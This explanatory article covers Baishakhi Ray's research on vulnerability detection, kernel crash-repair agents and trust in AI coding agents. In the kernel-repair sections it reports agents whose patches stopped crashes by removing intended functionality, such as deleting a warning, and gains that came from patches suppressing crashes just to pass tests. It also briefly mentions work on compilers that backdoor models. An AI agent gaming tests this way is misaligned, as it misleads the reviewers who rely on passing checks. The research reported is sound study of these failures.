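| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 89.6% | 2.3% |

The study's best-known result is the fall from 68.3% to 3.1%, but this exaggerates the difference between the two datasets because it also reflects the move to unfamiliar data with different labels. The fairer comparison is between 68.3% and 18.1%, the score after training on PrimeVul itself, which is still a drop of about 50 points.

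Ding and colleagues argued that even F1 does not reflect what matters to developers, who will stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They proposed a score that caps the false alarm rate. A detector gives each function a probability of being vulnerable, and the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of safe functions. The score is the share of vulnerable functions it then misses, so lower is better.

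In a hypothetical project with 10,000 functions, 200 of them vulnerable, the limit allows up to 49 false alarms, or 0.5% of the 9,800 safe functions. A detector that finds 20 flaws within this limit misses 180, a score of 90%. A developer might read 69 warnings to find those 20 flaws and would still ship the other 180. The five open models that the team trained on PrimeVul missed between 89% and 92% of flaws within the same limit. Two changes to the training method, including one that penalised missed flaws more heavily, made little difference.

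The pairs test whether a model detects what a repair has changed. GPT-4, which the team asked to reason step by step, judged both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It scored lower because it gave both versions the same answer in nearly 79% of pairs, which meant one answer was always wrong, whereas random guesses differ in about half of pairs. When GPT-4's two answers differed, both were correct about 61% of the time, which suggests a weak ability to tell the versions apart.

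### Criticism of PrimeVul and newer results

Whether a function is safe often depends on code outside it. A function that copies text into a buffer, for example, may be safe only if every caller checks the length first. PrimeVul's standard test gives the model only the function. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that this may be "asking an impossible question", even of a human, and recommended giving models more context. The problem affects much of the field. Sejfia, Das and colleagues point out in *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) that detectors that examine one unit of code at a time work well when the whole flaw lies inside that unit. PrimeVul's labelling rules probably favour such flaws, since one of them accepts only patches that changed a single function.

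Length is another weakness. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) report in *SecCodePRM* that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's unpaired data can be three times as long as safe ones on average. A model could exploit this by flagging long functions without learning anything about security. The paired data is much less open to this shortcut because the two versions of each function are nearly identical.

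PrimeVul also covers only C and C++. In *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and Dahlén (2024) tested models on five other languages and got F1 scores from 24% to 70%, with the best results in JavaScript. But the models flagged 6% to 69% of the safe code, far above PrimeVul's limit. The training data came from CVEfixes, where only about half of the "vulnerable" labels were correct, according to a figure cited by Ding and colleagues.

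The PrimeVul scores are for models from early 2024. In February 2026, Yu and colleagues reported a far better result on the pairs with a model about the size of StarCoder2. Most earlier detectors learned from a single label for a whole function. Yu's team divided each function into short blocks and marked a block unsafe if the repair had changed it. They then trained the model to judge each block given the code before it.

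This model classified both versions correctly in 93.7% of PrimeVul's pairs. In the other 6.3% it labelled both versions safe, so it raised no false alarms on repaired code. In 2024, Ding, Ray and their co-authors wrote of code language models' "inherent incapability to detect vulnerabilities". The new result suggests that the training method was a large part of the problem.

Yu's model did less well on other datasets. Its accuracy fell from 97% on the PrimeVul pairs to 72% on four kinds of flaw in SVEN, a small dataset with labels checked by hand. On PreciseBugs, which includes programs of more than 20,000 tokens, its F1 score was 59%. The PrimeVul pairs also contain as many vulnerable functions as safe ones, while flaws are rare in real projects, so results on the pairs are a poor guide to how many false alarms a developer would face.

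When a detector reports a flaw, a developer still has to confirm that it is real. FaultLine, a 2025 project from Ray's group listed on her *Publications* page, uses coding agents to generate proofs of vulnerability, which are tests that trigger a flaw. A developer can run such a test instead of relying on the model's judgement.

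## The current research group and Ray's position on trust in coding agents

FaultLine is one of several recent projects in which Ray's group works with coding agents, systems that let a language model plan, use software tools and change a codebase over many steps. In late May 2026, the ARiSE Lab's website listed one postdoctoral researcher, six doctoral students and eight other students. The lab focuses on neurosymbolic methods, which combine a learned model with program analysis or formal reasoning. One example is C2SaferRust, a 2025 system by Vikram Nitin, Ray and two others that translates C programs into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors.

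The lab's funders include the National Science Foundation, Google, IBM, Amazon, Capital One and Red Hat. Ray also works with Amazon's researchers as an Amazon Scholar. Her biography in the programme of the *AI for Code Industry Roundtable* (2026), a meeting she co-organised in Singapore, places her with the Amazon Q Agentic AI team, which builds agents for software developers. She therefore has ties to companies that sell the kind of tool she studies.

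Of the nine alumni on the lab's page, three went straight into faculty posts: Yangruibo Ding at UCLA, Kexin Pei at the University of Chicago and Dongdong She at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Saikat Chakraborty and Nitin joined Microsoft Research, Rahul Krishna joined IBM Research, and Yuchi Tian joined Facebook. Ziyuan Zhong went to the investment firm Squarepoint and Chong Tang to Walmart Labs. Simin Chen, the current postdoc, has accepted a faculty post at George Mason University. The list doesn't include formal supervisors, so some of the nine may not have been Ray's own doctoral students. Pei and Dongdong She, for instance, also wrote several papers with Suman Jana, Ray's co-author on Frankencerts.

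### Repairing crashes in the Linux kernel

One of the group's main agent projects concerns the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory and hardware and has more than 20 million lines of code. A tool called Syzkaller feeds it automatically generated requests until it crashes, and developers have fixed more than 6,000 of the crashes found this way. A typical report contains machine-generated diagnostics and a small program, the reproducer, that triggers the crash again, but no human-written explanation of what went wrong or what the code should have done. Compiling and testing one attempted fix can take half an hour or more.

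In *KGym* (2024), Alex Mathai, Chenxi Huang, Ray and colleagues introduced a platform that compiles and tests kernels in bulk, and a benchmark of 279 crashes that developers had already fixed. The team ran more than 17,000 jobs on the platform, and even the strongest models of the time did poorly. On the 117 bugs with the least source code to read, ten attempts per bug stopped only ten of the crashes.

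The group next built an agent, released in 2025 as CrashFixer and since renamed. Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *kAgent*, modelled it on the routine of a kernel developer. In one case, a driver for Wacom drawing tablets had crashed. The agent read the crash report, the source code and a log of the functions that had run. It listed possible causes, each with a plan for a fix, and chose the one that best fitted the evidence: a packet length of zero had reached a function that can't handle zero. It then wrote several patches, discarded any that didn't compile and tested the one closest to its plan. That patch added a check that returns an error when the length is zero. Kernel developers discussing the same bug had proposed the same check in a different function. When a patch fails its test, the agent revises its explanation of the crash and tries again.

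Much of the work went into the tools around the model. A full log can have 100,000 entries, so the tools cut it down to the part around the crash, about 12 entries on average. They also recompile only the files a patch changes, which reduces the build time on a small machine from 19 minutes to under three.

The agent stopped about 65% of the 279 crashes when the team told it which file to change, and 54.5% when it had to find the file itself. Part of the improvement over 2024 came from better models. On the 117 smaller bugs, the same design stopped about 58 crashes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 77 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

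But a patch that stops a kernel crash may still be wrong. Mathai and colleagues compared 79 patches that had stopped a crash with the developers' own fixes. They judged 26 equivalent and 12 helpful, meaning the patch addressed the right cause but imperfectly. The other 41, just over half, stopped the crash by changing or removing something the kernel was supposed to do. In one of these, the agent deleted a warning about a case the kernel's code didn't handle, instead of adding the missing case as the developers did.

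### A benchmark that renews itself

Some fixes in the 2024 benchmark date from 2018, so a newer model's training data may include the answers. To avoid this, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, built a benchmark that collects new crashes every week, keeps those it can reproduce and runs agents on them. A fix made after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. The first edition contains 534 bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025.

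The benchmark runs the reproducer 25 times on the patched kernel to check that the crash is gone. It also measures how much the files and functions the agent changed overlap with those the developer changed. Finally, a language model compares the patch with the developer's fix and counts the two as equivalent only if their structure and logic are the same. The model agreed with people about 90% of the time on the 79 patches from the earlier study.

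Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the comparison, stopped 74% of crashes on the first attempt, but only about 20% of its patches were equivalent to the developers'. The share of correct fixes lies between these figures, because a patch can differ from the developer's and still be right. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Google, whose Gemini models were among those tested. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

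| Test | Crash stopped | Equivalent to the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, agent can't test its patch | 58.1% | 15.0% |
| One attempt, agent can test its patch | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| Best of ten attempts, bugs fixed before the model's cutoff | 92.2% | 33.0% |
| Best of ten attempts, bugs fixed after the cutoff | 88.9% | 26.3% |

The first two rows matter most for trust. When the agent could test its own patches, it stopped many more crashes, but its patches matched the developers' patches hardly more often. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to patches that suppress the crash without repairing the cause. A passing test is therefore weaker evidence of a correct fix when the agent revised its patch until that test passed.

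The last two rows are the evidence that models benefit from having seen old fixes. The abstract gives the advantage as up to 25%, which is the relative increase from 26.3% to 33.0%, or about seven percentage points. With 218 older bugs and 316 newer ones, a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if the two groups were equally hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did slightly better on the older bugs, so memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is not yet strong.

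### Security and function together

A patch can preserve a program's function and still be insecure. Suppose a model writes code that returns a user's file when given its name. The code may work for every ordinary name but also return files from other people's folders, and a test of function alone would pass it. CWEval, a 2025 benchmark listed on Ray's *Publications* page and written by Jinjun Peng, Ray and three others, addresses this by running generated code and testing function and security together.

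Ray's group has also studied compilers for AI models, which convert a model into a form that runs efficiently on particular hardware. *Your compiler is backdooring your model*, by Chen, Peng, Ray and two others, shows that compiling a model can change its behaviour. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### "Programming with trust"

Ray has set out her views on coding agents mainly in joint articles. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a short opinion piece she co-wrote, argues that AI software engineers need at least as much trust as human ones. Its first author, Abhik Roychoudhury, is a professor at the National University of Singapore whose own coding agent, AutoCodeRover, now belongs to the software company Sonar. For decades, programmers' main difficulty has been the growing size of software.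 The version published in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026 predicts that trust will become a growing concern alongside size, and calls this "programming with trust".

The article asks why programmers trust a colleague's code more than a model's. Part of the answer is that a colleague has a reputation and can usually explain or correct the code later. An agent has to earn trust in other ways, and the four authors propose several:

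- The agent writes tests along with its code and runs static analysis on the result.
- It infers a specification for each function, a statement of what the function should do, and uses it to justify its changes.
- It writes code in a language that allows a computer to prove that the code meets its specification.
- Guardrails filter malicious requests before they reach the model and check the code that comes out.

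They also suggest confidence scores, because AutoCodeRover's clients had found the volume of generated code overwhelming. They expect people to delegate work to agents and continue to oversee it, and do not expect full automation.

The first three proposals all depend on knowing what the code should do. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over $100, but a programmer mistakenly includes orders of exactly $100. An agent that infers the specification from the code may conclude that the discount starts at $100. It can then write tests that pass and even prove that the function meets this specification, but the shop still undercharges for $100 orders. A test catches the mistake only if somebody supplies the right price for a $100 order.

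Ray and Roychoudhury later gave this problem more weight. In *Skills for the future software profession*, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) write that language models have largely automated the search for proofs, so the harder task is now finding the right specification. They want agents to draft specifications from documentation, code and bug reports, and they want developers to judge whether the drafts match what users want. In the shop example, someone who knows the discount policy could correct one line of the specification without reading the rest of the program.

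### Inspecting evidence

Ray's second position paper on the subject is *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), written with Chen and with Aldeida Aleti and Rashina Hoda of Monash University. It distinguishes trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify that decision. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, so popularity with developers is poor evidence of quality.

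The four authors deliberately require more than the ability to write code unaided before they would call an agent a software engineer. The agent must also handle work beyond coding, such as clarifying requirements; plan and use tools; collaborate with people and other agents; and respect human values and constraints, which includes being able to justify its decisions.

Aleti and her co-authors then consider how anyone could check such an agent. If people have to verify everything it produces, their attention limits how much it can do, but if they verify nothing, they will sometimes trust it wrongly. The paper proposes that developers inspect selected evidence about the code, how the agent produced it and the setting in which people will use it. For a change to a payment system, this might mean reading the test results, the list of files the agent changed and the points it was unsure about,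 instead of 3,000 lines of code. Review would also continue after a developer approves a change.

This depends on which evidence the reviewer sees. A reviewer of the kernel patches who saw only a passing crash test would have approved all 79, including the 41 that damaged the kernel's functions. Aleti and colleagues acknowledge that some of what matters for trust is hard to measure, which they call a measurement gap. Their vision paper reports no experiment on whether inspecting evidence works better than reading code.

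Of these writings by Ray, the paper also comes closest to addressing wider questions about AI. It includes privacy, fairness, regulatory compliance and effects on society among the properties of a trustworthy agent. Huang and colleagues, including Ray, briefly note that people could misuse more capable systems for modifying code. They consider the risk from their benchmark limited because it evaluates agents rather than providing a new one.

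### The roundtables and agents that decline

Ray and Roychoudhury organised two meetings on AI for code in 2026, one in Singapore on 19 January and one in New York on 3 June. Each drew roughly 30 to 40 people. The participants listed for the New York meeting, the *Trustworthy AI for Code Industry Roundtable* (2026), came from universities and from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and IBM.

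In *Agentic AI SE*, their slides for that meeting, Ray and Roychoudhury (2026) argued that an agent should be well calibrated, meaning its confidence should match its chance of being right. When it is unsure, it should decline: "better say no than hallucinate". This would spare reviewers some work and keep some faulty code out of use. The slides also record a view from the Singapore meeting that precision matters more than recall for agents. Ray's work on PrimeVul had applied a similar priority to vulnerability detectors by capping their false alarms.

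Suppose one agent submits patches for 100 bugs, of which 60 are right. A more cautious agent submits 50, of which 45 are right. Its reviewers have half as many patches to read and five bad ones to catch instead of 40, but they get 15 fewer correct fixes. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a kernel or a payment system, but perhaps not for a throwaway prototype.

Caution helps only if the agent can tell its good patches from its bad ones. The slides propose combining tests, proofs, static analysis and review by another AI. Such checks are most useful when they fail in different ways. If the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, it may repeat one misunderstanding in all three. Another concern in the slides is whether agents' explanations of their own work are reliable, since these are mostly what users read.

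In their report on the two meetings, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray give another reason for automatic checks: participants had observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. They still hold human programmers liable for the correctness and security of such code, which leaves people responsible for programs they may not have read or understood. They call this gradual loss of understanding "cognitive debt" and recommend that teams keep specifications, prompts and records of the agents' work alongside the code.

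### Evidence on AI-written code and a published response

The observation about careless acceptance comes from the participants' experience, and the report gives no measurements. An earlier survey of 410 developers suggests otherwise. It found that even daily users of AI assistants accepted few of the initial suggestions, according to *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). But the survey dates from 2024, and developers may treat a short suggestion differently from a finished change by an agent.

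Tracking whether developers later revert or amend the patches they have accepted, as V and colleagues suggest, could provide better evidence. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to make twice as many changes, and the share they later revert does not rise. This would count against the fear that faster AI-assisted work must mean a higher proportion of bad changes, at least of the kind that developers notice and undo.

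A steady reversion rate would be weaker evidence that the code deserved trust, because doubling the output would still mean about twice as many reversions. Developers also revert only the mistakes they recognise, and they may repair a fault with a new change instead. A patch that silences a warning, like the one in the kernel study, could stay in place for years. The kernel results come from unusually difficult code and from models released by late 2025, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary software or for newer agents.

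V and colleagues responded to both of Ray's position papers, objecting that a team can't tell from a list of desirable properties which ones matter most in a particular case. In one of their examples, an agent writes a patch that makes a failing test pass. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the team mainly needs to know whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the patch without review, the team also needs to know how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone would notice it.

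They also point out that agents increasingly rely on one another. One agent may design a program, a second write it and a third test it. A developer who approved the design but never read the code then depends on all three agents. V and colleagues propose that each agent pass on a record of what it checked and what it could not verify.

The response adds detail to the position papers more than it contradicts them, since Aleti and colleagues had already written that trustworthiness depends on context. It is conceptual and reports no data, but it suggests an inexpensive experiment: run an agent several times on the same existing benchmark task and compare the patches. Large differences would be a reason for caution about leaving the agent unsupervised, although identical patches would show only that it is consistent.
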